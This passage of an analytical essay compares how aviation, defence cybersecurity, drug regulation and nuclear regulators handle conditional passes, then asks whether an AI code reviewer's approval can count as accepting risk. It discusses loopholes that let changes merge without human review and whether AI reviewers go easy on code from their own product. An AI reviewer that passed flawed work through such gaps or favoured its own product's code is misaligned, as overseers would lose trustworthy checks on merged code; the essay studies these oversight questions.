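In 2017, several of Boeing's own experts concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety. AirlineRatings' *Boeing knew of 737 MAX indicator problem in 2017* quotes their decision that the software was acceptable until "the next planned display system software update". Boeing had given its own mistake a conditional pass. Boeing said its senior leaders first heard of the problem after the Lion Air crash.

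According to AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019), both the bulletin and the directive issued that November described the alert as coming with the optional indicator. The FAA published the effect of the software mistake as though it were the design because Boeing had not yet told it about the mistake.

It is less clear how much harm the missing alert did. Boeing's *737 MAX Software Updates* describes the alert as extra context that helps explain why the two pilots' displays show different speeds and altitudes, and Boeing's position was that pilots could fly safely without it. Indonesia's accident investigators still listed its absence among the contributing factors. The aircraft had flown with the faulty sensor the day before the crash, and without the alert, that crew had nothing to report that would have pointed the mechanics to the sensor. A reviewer who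 considers only what pilots need in an emergency could easily miss the alert's use in maintenance.

Boeing said in a statement that the safety review board confirmed the original conclusion in December 2018 (ASDNews, 2019). This confirmation adds little, because the company was again judging its own decision, this time while a crash was under investigation.

The American military's matrix might not have caught the problem either. If Boeing's experts had used it and rated the missing alert as negligible, a program manager could have accepted the risk without asking the users. Sending large risks to senior people doesn't help when someone junior has wrongly rated a risk as small. NASA partly addresses this by making it part of its Technical Authorities' job to raise risks that they think a project has underestimated. A shop could similarly have a second engineer check a random sample of the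 findings that reviewers call minor.

### Signatures that mean nothing

The most common objection is that signing becomes a ritual, as the wing commander's signature on the Nimrod safety case illustrates. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that the Nimrod review criticised "paper safety".

One reason people sign without reading is that they have too much to sign. If the head of payments spent half an hour on each of the shop's 40 deferrals a week, the reviews would take 20 hours, and most people would soon stop reading them. If only two were serious enough to need that signature, the reviews would take one hour. The military's matrix reduces the number by leaving medium and low risks with the program manager. NASA says it doesn't want a formal process for every minor risk, and NIST's authorizing officials get an executive summary along with the full set of documents. The Nimrod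 review proposed replacing safety cases with "Risk Cases" that are short, easy to understand and in proportion to the danger.

None of this ensures that anyone reads the summary. NASA also requires managers to record their reasons for accepting a risk and the assumptions behind the decision. A manager can copy these from an earlier form, but a later investigator will at least have a specific claim to check.

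### Rank without expertise

A head of acquisition may know very little about batteries. Under each set of rules, the senior person gets advice from someone who knows more, but the advisers have different amounts of power. NIST's control assessor can describe a problem and recommend a repair, but the official decides. In the military, a representative of the users has to agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, but that person knows more about using the truck than about how its battery fails. A NASA Technical Authority has the technical knowledge and can send the decision to a higher level. Britain's duty holders rely on engineers' assessments, so a poor assessment could mislead a duty holder much as one misled the Nimrod team.

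An expert deciding alone would have the opposite weakness. A battery engineer can estimate the chance of a fire but can't move the soldiers to another building or delay the purchase by six months, and may not know how badly the Army needs the trucks.

### When everyone wants to launch

The person who accepts a risk often has a deadline to meet. Lawrence Mulloy, who repeatedly waived the launch constraint before Challenger, also managed the booster project. NIST's authorizing officials are often responsible for the work that a delay would hold up. This is partly intentional, because someone who suffered from accidents but not from delays would have little reason to approve anything.

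The military sends decisions about its largest risks to executives who oversee many programmes, so one late truck probably matters less to them. It also consults the users' representative, although soldiers waiting for new trucks may be as impatient as the people building them. Duty holders have a strong reason to care about the crews under their command, but they also have missions to fly. NASA's Technical Authorities don't run the projects they judge, which is probably the best of the four protections against pressure from a single project's deadline.

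It protects less well against pressure that the whole organisation shares. With Starliner, for example, NASA as a whole wanted a second company able to carry crews. If a Technical Authority escalates a disagreement, the manager one level up may want the flight as much as the manager below. An outside regulator is under less of that pressure, but it can only question the decisions it hears about, and the FAA did not hear about Boeing's decisions until after the Lion Air crash.

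## What terms keep a conditional pass from becoming permanent?

In 2017 Boeing's experts accepted the broken alert on the 737 MAX until the next planned software update. This tied the repair to an event rather than a date, and the alert still didn't work on the Lion Air aircraft that crashed the following year. Anyone who grants a conditional pass has to decide what may wait, for how long, what protects people in the meantime, who may extend the deadline, and what happens when it passes.

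Three American schemes set different terms for a conditional pass. Airlines may fly with certain equipment broken. Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, defence contractors may win work before they have finished securing their computers. Under accelerated approval, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may approve a drug before anyone has shown that it helps patients.

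| | Airline equipment | CMMC, Level 2 | Accelerated approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may wait | Repairs to items on an approved list | Mostly the least important requirements, up to a total | Proof that the drug helps patients |
| For how long | Usually 3, 10 or 120 days | 180 days | Until a date set for each trial |
| Protection meanwhile | Specific limits on the flight | None required for each item | Mainly monitoring of the trial |
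| Who may extend | The airline once, for 3-day and 10-day items, and otherwise the regulator | The rule provides no extension | Many trials have simply run late |
| At the deadline | The aircraft may not fly | The status lapses | The approval continues unless someone withdraws it |

If nobody does anything, the aircraft stops flying and the contractor loses its status, but the drug stays on sale.

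### Flying with broken equipment

Everything installed on an airliner normally has to work before takeoff. FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) describes the main exception, the minimum equipment list (MEL). The list exists because not every flight needs every item. An aircraft that stays out of icing conditions can do without its de-icing equipment, and one that flies only by day can do without a landing light.

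A board of FAA inspectors and technical specialists starts from the manufacturer's proposal and draws up a master list, for each type of aircraft, of the equipment that may be out of order when it flies. Each airline then writes its own list, which the FAA must approve and which can be stricter than the master list but not looser. Any item that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list has to work. When something breaks an hour before departure, nobody at the gate has to argue about whether that kind of fault can ever wait, because specialists have already decided that without time pressure.

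The list puts each item in one of four repair categories:

- **A:** an interval written for that item, which can be a number of days, flights or hours.
- **B:** 3 consecutive calendar days.
- **C:** 10 consecutive calendar days.
- **D:** 120 consecutive calendar days.

The day of discovery doesn't count, so if a pilot records a category B fault at 10 a.m. on 26 January, mechanics have until midnight at the end of 29 January to fix it.

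Most of the protection comes from conditions attached to the item, which the FAA insists must be specific. Its example of wording that it may not approve is "May be inoperative or missing if alternate procedures are established and used." An acceptable condition for a broken distance-measuring instrument is that the flight stays below a stated altitude. Some items also require a mechanic to do something first, such as lock a valve shut. The flight's paperwork should list the fault so that the crew and dispatcher can plan around it.

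An airline may extend a category B or C repair once, by no more than the original interval, and should tell the FAA within 24 hours. A repair due in three days can therefore take six without anyone's permission, but the FAA hears about it and can withdraw the privilege from an airline that abuses it. Any further extension needs the FAA's approval, as does any extension for categories A and D. Once the time is up, the aircraft can't fly until mechanics have made the repair. Because a grounded aircraft earns nothing, the airline has a strong reason to keep the part in stock.

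The FAA also expects supervisors to review the number of deferred items on each aircraft, the reason for any delay, and the expected repair date. Those program requirements set no maximum number of deferred items. The FAA warns, however, that one fault can make another more serious, which separate rules for each item would not account for.

### Limits on the worst item and on the total

CMMC protects sensitive but unclassified military information on contractors' computers. eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) sets 110 requirements for Level 2. A contractor that meets them all scores 110. For each unmet requirement, the assessor subtracts five points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of the information, three if the effect is specific and confined, and one if it is limited or indirect.

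A contractor can get a conditional status if it satisfies three conditions:

1. Its score is at least 80% of the maximum, which works out at 88.
2. Every unmet requirement is worth one point. The only exception is encryption that the contractor uses but that lacks the required federal validation, which costs three.
3. None of the unmet requirements is on a list of six that may never wait, which includes an up-to-date security plan and logs of who enters the building.

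A contractor that misses one five-point requirement scores 105, well above the 88 that the first condition requires, but it fails the second condition and can't get conditional status. A contractor that misses 23 one-point requirements meets the second condition but fails the first, with a score of 87. Together, the two conditions mean that more than half of the requirements can never be deferred and that no contractor can defer more than 22.

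The contractor then has 180 days to finish the work and pass a second assessment, which covers only the unmet requirements. The matching purchasing rule in the Federal Register (2025) has the same limit. If the contractor misses the deadline, its status expires, and it can't win new contracts that require the status until it earns it again. The government can also use the usual remedies under any current contract. The next full assessment is due three years after the date of the conditional status, even if the contractor uses all 180 days.

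The rules also allow a problem to stay open longer in two cases. A "temporary deficiency" is a fault that appears after the contractor has met a requirement and that has a fix available or in progress, such as when a patch invalidates approved encryption. An "enduring exception" is a system that can't reasonably comply, such as some test equipment. With the right documents, the requirement counts as met in both cases, and a temporary deficiency has no standard time limit. Some allowance is probably unavoidable, because patches regularly break things that used to work. But a contractor on day 170 has an obvious reason to call unfinished work a temporary deficiency, much as NASA's managers called the foam loss an "action". The rules try to prevent this by generally excluding requirements the contractor is still putting in place for the first time.

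Whether anyone catches such relabelling depends on who does the second assessment. If an outside firm did the first, an outside firm has to do the second, but a contractor that assessed itself also checks its own repairs. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the next phase of CMMC, which would have required outside assessments for many contractors from 10 November. Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*, reports that the self-assessment phase remains in effect. A senior company official still has to attest to compliance, but the same company can defer a requirement, carry it out and certify that it has done so.

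The suspension also shows that a strict scheme can have serious drawbacks. *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026) reports that government research had suggested the new phase would drive many businesses out of defence work. A task force has since outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems, according to *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, October 2026).

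### Drugs that stayed on sale

Showing that a drug helps patients live longer or better can take years. For serious conditions, the FDA can instead approve a drug based on an early sign, such as a laboratory measurement, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit is real. AJMC (2025) describes the approval as conditional because the manufacturer needs results from that trial to keep it.

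The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reported on overdue trials in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and the end of 2021, according to Medical Economics, and 104 of them still had incomplete trials as of May 2022. For 35 of those 104 (34%), at least one trial had passed its original completion date, by about 20 months on average. The four longest delays ranged from five to nearly twelve years.

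Many of the 104 approvals were recent and their trials weren't due yet, so the 34% isn't the chance that a trial will finish late. One late trial tested Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The trial finished in 2019, 64 months overdue, and didn't confirm a benefit, BioPharma Dive reports. The FDA didn't withdraw the approval until April 2023, according to BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA’s Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs*. So doctors could prescribe Makena for more than five years while the trial was late, and for about four more after it finished.

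Manufacturers or the FDA had withdrawn about 36 accelerated approvals, or 13% of the total. This doesn't show how many drugs failed their trials, because some withdrawals may have had other causes and, as with Makena, an approval can outlast a failed trial. Half of the withdrawals had come since January 2021, about as many in a year and a half as in the previous 28 years. In 2021 a panel of cancer experts reviewed a group of unconfirmed approvals, and drugmakers withdrew several after the panel voted against them. Approvals seem to have ended when someone reviewed them, more than when their deadlines passed.

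Manufacturers have little financial reason to finish the trials quickly. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on 18 drugs whose trials were overdue. Approval can also slow the trial, because a patient who can already get the drug from a doctor has less reason to join a study and perhaps receive a placebo.

A 2022 law gave the FDA more power to make sure the trial is under way before it approves the drug, and required manufacturers to report progress every six months, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation. Starting early should help with recruitment, and regular reports should reveal a stalled trial sooner, but neither change makes an approval lapse automatically.

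It is too early to judge the law by the inspector general's later work, which mostly concerns older decisions. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* examined 24 drugs and raised concerns about three. One was eteplirsen, which still had no confirmed benefit eight years after the FDA approved it in 2016. Pharmacy Times (2025) quotes the inspector general as calling confirmatory trials the FDA's "primary guardrail" and saying they had been "limited in execution".

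There is a reasonable argument against letting drug approvals expire automatically. If an approval lapsed because a trial was slow, people with a fatal disease might lose a drug that was working, whereas airline passengers can usually take another aircraft if theirs is grounded. Automatic expiry suits work that can stop without hurting anyone, such as the shop's payment endpoint, because switching it off costs the shop sales but doesn't endanger customers.

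### The postponed inspection at Davis-Besse

A conditional pass can be a mistake even when its deadline is short and everyone respects it. In August 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a bulletin about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid, or head, of a reactor's pressure vessel. A badly cracked nozzle could shoot out of the head and let the reactor's cooling water escape. The NRC wanted the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December.

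FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to inspect later. The NRC had prepared an order to shut the reactor down by the deadline, according to a report published by the anti-nuclear group NIRS. After a meeting in late November, the NRC's staff agreed to let the reactor run until 16 February 2002. In a draft titled *Status of the Staff's Review*, the staff put the risk above the agency's normal guidelines but judged that it was not "undue".

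| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2001 | The NRC issues its bulletin |
| 28 November 2001 | FirstEnergy presents a revised risk assessment and commits to a February shutdown |
| 31 December 2001 | The original inspection deadline passes |
| 16 February 2002 | Davis-Besse shuts down and the inspection begins |
| 6–10 March 2002 | FirstEnergy tells the NRC about a large cavity in the head, next to a nozzle |

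FirstEnergy kept to the 47-day extension, as the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* confirms. The NRC's bulletin and its decision concerned cracked nozzles. The problem was that the NRC had in effect assumed that the head around the nozzles was sound, and that FirstEnergy's earlier inspections would have revealed any serious damage. But corrosion had eaten into the head, and the NRC later told Congress that FirstEnergy's inspection of it had been inadequate.

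Postponing an inspection is different from postponing a repair. Mechanics who defer repairing a broken landing light know what is broken. The NRC postponed the inspection that would have shown it what was broken, so it had to estimate the risk from the information that the inspection was meant to improve. A team that merges code now and reviews it later, as Meta does with RADAR's Verification, is in a similar position, although a bad merge is far easier to undo.

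The NRC's chairman objected that it was unfair to criticise the staff's decision on the nozzles over corrosion that nobody expected. That is partly right. A cavity that size presumably took much longer than 47 days to form, so meeting the original deadline would have revealed it a few weeks earlier but not prevented it. But the damaged reactor ran for those extra weeks, and some criticisms don't depend on hindsight. *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by Congress's audit agency, found that the NRC had no guidance for deciding whether a plant should shut down. Staff borrowed guidance meant for licence changes, didn't always follow it, and generally didn't record how they had applied it. Their risk estimate was too low, yet it still exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. The NRC's inspector general (2003) concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy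 the cost of an early shutdown.

### A record for each deferred finding

A software team could write these terms into a short record whenever it defers a finding. On the earlier figures, the payment endpoint should fail outright if it goes live to everyone without a rate limit. But suppose the head of payments wants to try it with a few customers while the developer builds the limit. The record might look like this:

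| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding and severity | No cap on requests from one caller. Critical on the open internet. The trial assumes that only invited customers can reach the endpoint, and an engineer tested this today |
| Owner | The developer who will build the limit, by name |
| Acceptor | The head of payments |
| Safeguard | The server accepts payments from 200 long-standing customers only, and switches the endpoint off after 20 declined cards in an hour |
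| Expiry | Seven days from launch, when the server switches the endpoint off |
| Extension | Once, for up to seven days, by the head of payments, with a written reason |
| Evidence of closure | A second engineer sends 1,000 rapid requests from one account and sees the server refuse all but the first ten. The test stays in the automated checks |
| Open items | This is the fourth. The team's limit is 20 |

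Whoever accepts the risk of a deferred fix has to be senior enough for that level of risk, as in the military's matrix. The owner makes the fix, and someone else should also check it.

The severity entry includes an assumption because of Davis-Besse. If the gateway lets anyone through to the endpoint, the safeguard is worthless and the head of payments accepted a different risk from the real one. Writing the assumption down lets someone test it before the launch. The safeguard must also be specific, because "monitor closely" would be as vague as the conditions the FAA turns down.

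We can use the earlier calculation to work out how effective the safeguard has to be. A fail had a loss of 1, and a conditional pass had a loss of 3.2, made up of 0.2 for tracking and three tenths of a harm of 10. If the safeguard lets through only a share s of the harm, the loss from a conditional pass falls to 0.2 + 3s. This is below 1 only when s is below about 0.27, so the safeguard would have to prevent about 73% of the harm.

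The automatic switch-off makes that easier. Two of the three tenths came from the 22% of repairs that developers never made. Once the endpoint switches itself off, the shop loses sales over a forgotten repair instead of being exposed to fraud indefinitely. If each of those outages costs one unit, as the original delay would have, the conditional pass costs about 0.2 + 0.22 + s, and the safeguard has to prevent only 42% of the harm. Without a safeguard, the pass would cost 1.42, more than the one unit for delaying, so a firm deadline alone doesn't justify letting the endpoint go live.

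The deadline also has to come before the danger, unlike the due date for the foam explanation in the Columbia case. If the shop plans to advertise the new app on Thursday, the record should expire on Wednesday. As with the FAA's category A, the limit could be a number of uses, such as the first 500 payments, instead of a date.

### When the list is full

The cap on open items limits how many findings a team can defer, based on how quickly it closes them. If developers take two weeks on average to close a record, a team with a limit of 20 can defer ten findings a week. To defer 40 a week, it would have to close them in an average of three and a half days. When the list is full, the next finding blocks its merge until someone closes an old record, which gives developers who want to ship new work a reason to finish old repairs. A team could also copy CMMC and count points, so that one serious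 finding uses as much of the limit as several small ones.

A cap gives people a reason to keep problems off the list. They might call a serious finding minor, close a record without doing the work, or say nothing. The second engineer's test makes a false closure harder, and spot checks of findings labeled minor would catch some that are serious. Keeping trivial findings off the list also helps. The FAA has a separate, lighter procedure for furnishings and other equipment with no effect on safety, and a typo in a help page similarly doesn't need an acceptor.

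Some current tools do parts of this job. Bernstein's *Review-bot acknowledgement protocol* sorts comments from a software project's two AI reviewers into those a developer must address and those that are only informative. A merge gate blocks the change until every comment in the first group has a fix or an acknowledgement with a short reason. Every morning, a program searches changes merged in the past 30 days for unaddressed findings and lists them in a single follow-up pull request.

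That sweep would find a missing rate limit that somebody merged without comment, but not one that a developer had acknowledged with "will fix later", because the acknowledgement counts as resolving the finding. The protocol doesn't require such a deferral to have an owner or an expiry date. A finding also drops out of the search after 30 days, so a team that ignores the follow-up pull request for a month gets no new reminder.

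In August 2026, GitHub began letting developers choose a reason when they close a comment from its Copilot reviewer: "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". These options distinguish a false alarm from a real problem that somebody decided to leave, which a plain "resolved" does not. But "Won't fix" doesn't show whether that person was entitled to accept the risk, and a developer who plans to add a missing rate limit next week has no accurate option.

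## Can an AI reviewer's approval count as accepting the risk?

Since 1 September 2026, Copilot's assessment of a change on GitHub can count as an approval towards a merge, but only if an administrator allows it. A company can keep Copilot approvals off everywhere, an organisation within it can turn them on for chosen repositories, and a repository's administrators can limit Copilot to certain file paths. If someone pushes new code after Copilot approves, the approval lapses, as a human reviewer's would.

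Suppose the shop's main branch requires one approval, and an administrator lets Copilot supply it for every file outside the payments folder. A developer edits a shared function that counts requests. Because the function is in another folder, Copilot can approve the edit, and it does. The edit breaks the payment endpoint's rate limit. No one clearly accepted that risk. The administrator decided that Copilot could approve certain files, perhaps without thinking about fraud. The developer relied on the approval, and the head of payments never heard about the change.

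*AI 可以核准 PR 了，先別急著把它算進 Required Approval* (ryanvale, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese developers' site, describes how this can happen without anyone noticing. When two engineers share a repository that requires one approval, both know that a green tick means the other person has looked. Once Copilot's approval counts, the tick looks the same and the rule works as before, but the engineers can no longer assume that the other person has looked.

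### Zero, one or two people

Anthropic's Claude Code team has gone further than most in deciding which changes a person needs to see. As Wang described the process in October 2026, Claude runs the tests before there is a pull request, and a second agent reviews the code without having seen the first one's work. On the pull request, several agents look for bugs while others vote on each finding, and a separate review covers security. An open finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier then sorts the change by risk and determines whether it needs zero, one or two human approvals.

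Changes to some files always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists billing, the program that updates Claude Code on users' machines, and the files that control the automated checks, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author.

In this design, the AI reviewers don't knowingly accept any risk, because any problem they find stops the merge. The classifier has the more consequential job, because when it requires no approvals, in effect nobody but the author needs to look at the change.

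The team's principle for responsibility is "You land it, you own it." This is simple to apply when an engineer merges the change. But Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that Claude Tag, an agent that takes requests in Slack, lands 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests, so someone has to trace each of those merges back to a person. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, describes a case where that person is less obvious. A product manager asked Claude Tag only whether anyone was already fixing a confusing page of documentation. Claude Tag opened a pull request with a fix, a documentation reviewer approved it, and the change merged that evening. It hardly matters who owns a corrected help page, but it would matter a great deal for a change to a payment endpoint.

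### What the falling revert rate leaves open

The share of merges that the team reverted fell by more than 40% from June to September, while the number of merges more than doubled. This is some evidence against a collapse in quality, since the share should have risen if moving most of the reading to machines had let through many more of the faults that engineers revert.

It is weaker evidence that quality improved. With exactly twice the merges and a share exactly 40% lower, the team would have reverted 20% more changes in total. Splitting changes into smaller ones can also lower the revert rate. A team that merges 100 changes and reverts five has a revert rate of 5%. If it split every change in two and reverted only the faulty halves, it would merge 200 and revert 2.5%, although the same five faults got through. Nothing suggests that the Claude Code team did this deliberately, but coding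 agents make it easy to open many small pull requests.

The team also puts new features behind flags, which are switches that turn a feature off without removing its code. An engineer can switch off a broken feature and repair it the next day without reverting anything. This is good for users, but it makes reverts a less complete count of mistakes. Even the true fault rate wouldn't show whether the right person had agreed to it.

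### Authority, answerability and repair

In safety fields, the person who accepts a risk normally has the authority to expose the organisation to a loss, must answer for the decision afterwards, and can do something about the problem. NIST, for instance, lets an authorizing official delegate nearly everything except the signed decision. The argument against treating an AI reviewer's approval as acceptance is that a model meets none of these three conditions.

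That claim is too strong, at least about repairs, because a coding agent can write the missing rate limit, probably faster than the developer can. Anthropic's PR Steward, an agent released in November, already fixes failing checks and responds to review comments, though Pogorelec notes that it doesn't approve or merge anything. But an agent can't postpone the shop's launch or compensate its customers after a fraud.

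An administrator can technically grant an AI reviewer authority with one setting, but the administrator may not have any authority over fraud losses to pass on.

Answerability is the hardest for an AI reviewer to supply. A model can give reasons for an approval when asked, but it loses nothing if the approval was wrong, and the company may have replaced it with a newer model by the time the fraud comes to light. Anthropic's training course assigns routine review passes to AI and leaves people to decide "whether the risk is acceptable". An earlier GitHub post similarly assigns responsibility for code from AI tools to whoever commits it.

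### The signature nobody read

Defenders of AI approval can reply that human approval often falls well short of this ideal. In the survey that Kerner reported, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it merges. But 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how much damage a change could do.

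Vercel found that people had approved more than half of the pull requests in its largest repository without comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Many of these approvals probably added little protection, though some may have followed a careful reading, and a one-line fix doesn't need five minutes.

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, is often cited as the success story for AI approval. Its article *AI is approving our pull requests* says that agents now drive over 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases, and that over 19% go through with no human reviewer. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, relays the company's report that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-authored backend changes, compared with 5.39% of human-authored ones, and that every past outage came from a change a person had approved.

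Neither figure compares AI approval with human approval. The revert rates depend on who wrote the code, and where agents write nearly everything, the changes people still write by hand may well be the unusual and difficult ones. If people approved almost every change until recently, they would also have approved almost every change that caused an outage, however well they reviewed.

Even so, the basic argument holds. Suppose the shop merges 1,000 changes a week and 50 are faulty. An engineer who signs without reading lets all 50 through. An AI reviewer that catches half lets 25 through, which makes the shop safer but still leaves a risk that somebody has to accept. The engineer who signs without reading hasn't accepted the risk either, because they don't know what they agreed to. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, since the AI may give the better verdict and someone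 with authority over the shop's losses must still decide whether 25 faulty changes a week is tolerable.

### Accepting a class of risks in advance

The head of payments can't review 1,000 changes a week, but could decide once that certain kinds of change may merge on an AI's verdict. The AI would then apply that decision to each change. Airlines have worked this way for decades. A crew that finds a broken landing light follows the airline's approved equipment list without asking anyone to accept the risk again.

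Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a product built for this. The team writes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each path and where Claude may approve. Billing code might need two people, and test data might need one once the AI review passes. When several rules match, the strictest applies. Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe mode, which shows the policy's result without enforcing it.

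The documentation is frank about how a change can get through with no human review beyond its author's:

- The team never made the check a requirement for merging.
- The policy asks for one person, and the author counts as that person.
- The policy asks for nobody, and a bot wrote the change.
- GitHub's own rule requires one approval, and Claude's counts.

A rule can also let Claude approve a change without starting a review, so the change can merge even though neither a person nor a model has checked it. A manager who signed off on "AI approval for routine changes" would probably be surprised that this was included.

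It also matters who can change the policy. With Claude Approvals, anyone who can merge a policy file into the main branch can turn the product on, although an owner of the organisation's Claude account can turn it off for everyone. The software company Ona is stricter. According to Stark, its Head of Product Design and Engineering must explicitly approve any change to the criteria or the reviewing agent's prompt, and any switch to a different AI model. The rule about switching models makes sense because the executive agreed to the error rate of one particular reviewer, and a new model may miss things that the old one caught, even if it is better on average.

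The comparison with aviation is weakest for borderline cases. Anyone can recognize a landing light, but a model often has to judge whether a change is low-risk. Suppose 100 of the shop's 1,000 weekly changes are risky, and the classifier labels 2% of those as routine. Two risky changes a week then merge without the human review that the policy requires. The head of payments has accepted the risk from those two only if someone has told them the 2% figure, which engineers could measure by checking a random sample of "routine" changes.

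A decision to accept a risk can also become outdated because the number of changes grows. Wang reports that the number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. If a class of 1,000 changes a day each had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a serious incident, a manager could reasonably accept the resulting average of one incident every 100 days. If the class grew twelvefold, as that repository did, there would be one about every eight days, even though the policy and the risk of each change stayed the same. An advance acceptance should therefore include a limit on the total risk, or at least a date for someone to review it.

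Accepting in advance that a reviewer will miss some faults is different from accepting a fault that it has found. Once the AI has reported a missing rate limit, the shop knows about the problem, and the policy covers it only if it allows that kind of problem to wait. A policy could reasonably allow this for a confusing error message and rule it out for anything that exposes payments. If the policy doesn't address the problem, the AI should escalate. Within those limits, an AI's approval can put a person's acceptance of the risk into effect, much as a flight crew does with the equipment list.

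### GreenLight's narrower version

InfoQ describes PyTorch's GreenLight, an open-source take on Meta's RADAR, as letting an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's own maintainers. In its May plan for the system, PyTorch (2026) restricted this to pull requests from maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the affected files, so an outside contributor can't use it to get around a human reviewer.

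This keeps a person with authority behind every change but removes the second person. That is a sensible trade for routine work, but people are bad at seeing mistakes in their own code, and maintainers are given the right to approve because of how well they judge other people's code. A second reviewer also protects the project if somebody steals a maintainer's account.

PyTorch has also said it would consider merging code that no person has reviewed if a person has reviewed the program that verifies it, though as of May it had no precedent for this. For the payment endpoint, an engineer would review the test that sends 1,000 rapid requests and leave the code to the agents. The idea is attractive where a test can capture everything that matters, but someone would think to write this test only if they had already thought of the rate limit.

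### Blame without control

If a fault gets through anyway, people will look for someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest the fault protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame for something they had little power to control.

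One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators took much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but its control-room light was off, so the operators thought it had closed. The light showed only whether the control system was signaling the valve to open. An engineer who merges a change because of a green tick may be in a similar position if the tick means only that a rule was satisfied.

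Kerner reports on a survey of who people expect to be accountable when one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. The requester may never have seen the code, chosen the reviewer or set the policy. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, the survey's sponsor, says his company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose the option of merging without one until their record improves.

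This gives engineers a reason to be careful, and it is fair if they could have known that the change was risky. "You land it, you own it" is fair under similar conditions. The owner needs access to the AI reviewers' findings and time to read them, and must be able to refuse or undo the merge without being punished for the delay. An engineer who gets 40 agent-written changes a day and a target for merging them is responsible for merges they don't control. In that case, the manager who set the target and accepted the policy should answer for the result.

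### Claude reviewing Claude

Safety engineers usually want someone other than the designer to assess a risk, and someone other than the assessor to accept it. When the same model writes and reviews the code, even the separation between designer and assessor is doubtful. Suppose an AI reviewer misses one serious bug in five. If five reviewers made independent mistakes, all five would miss about one bug in 3,000. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all five would still miss about one bug in ten, and adding more reviewers would barely help.

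paddo, a developer who blogs about coding agents, objects that every reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude. In paddo's own work, models from other companies review changes that Claude has already reviewed. They did this 51 times in five weeks, and 29 of those reviews turned up a serious bug that held up when Claude checked it. Two of the models independently found a refund that the code counted twice after a timeout.

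These numbers are rough, because the serious bugs came from only about ten changes, one of which accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review. More importantly, the comparison did not include a second review by Claude. PROBE showed that separate runs of one model often report different bugs, so a second pass by Claude would surely have found something new as well. Another of paddo's experiments gives stronger evidence, though it concerns writing code and covers a single change. Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

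Another worry is that an AI reviewer will be lenient with code from its own product. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found 248,641 pull requests with at least one AI review among 2.8 million public pull requests by coding agents. In 208,145 of these, an agent had reviewed work from its own product. They compared how much four reviewers wrote.

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request from its own product | Comments per pull request from other products |
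|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 |

Three of the four commented 58% to 65% more on their own product's work, the opposite of what you'd expect from favouritism. But this doesn't show that they were stricter, because the gap came mainly from a few pull requests with very many comments, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not match the two groups for size, language or project. They also didn't measure whether the comments were correct, and a reviewer could write eight comments about naming and still miss the rate limit.

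The study also can't test for shared blind spots, because two products can run on the same model and one product can offer several. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose planting known bugs in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the model that wrote the code, a related model and an unrelated one. Until someone runs that experiment, a team that wants independent review has reason to use a different company's model for at least one pass, but little basis for saying how much safety this adds.

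### Releasing a whole model

AI developers face the same question on a larger scale when they decide whether to release a model. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and other companies signed it. The code's safety chapter covers "systemic" risks from the most capable models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

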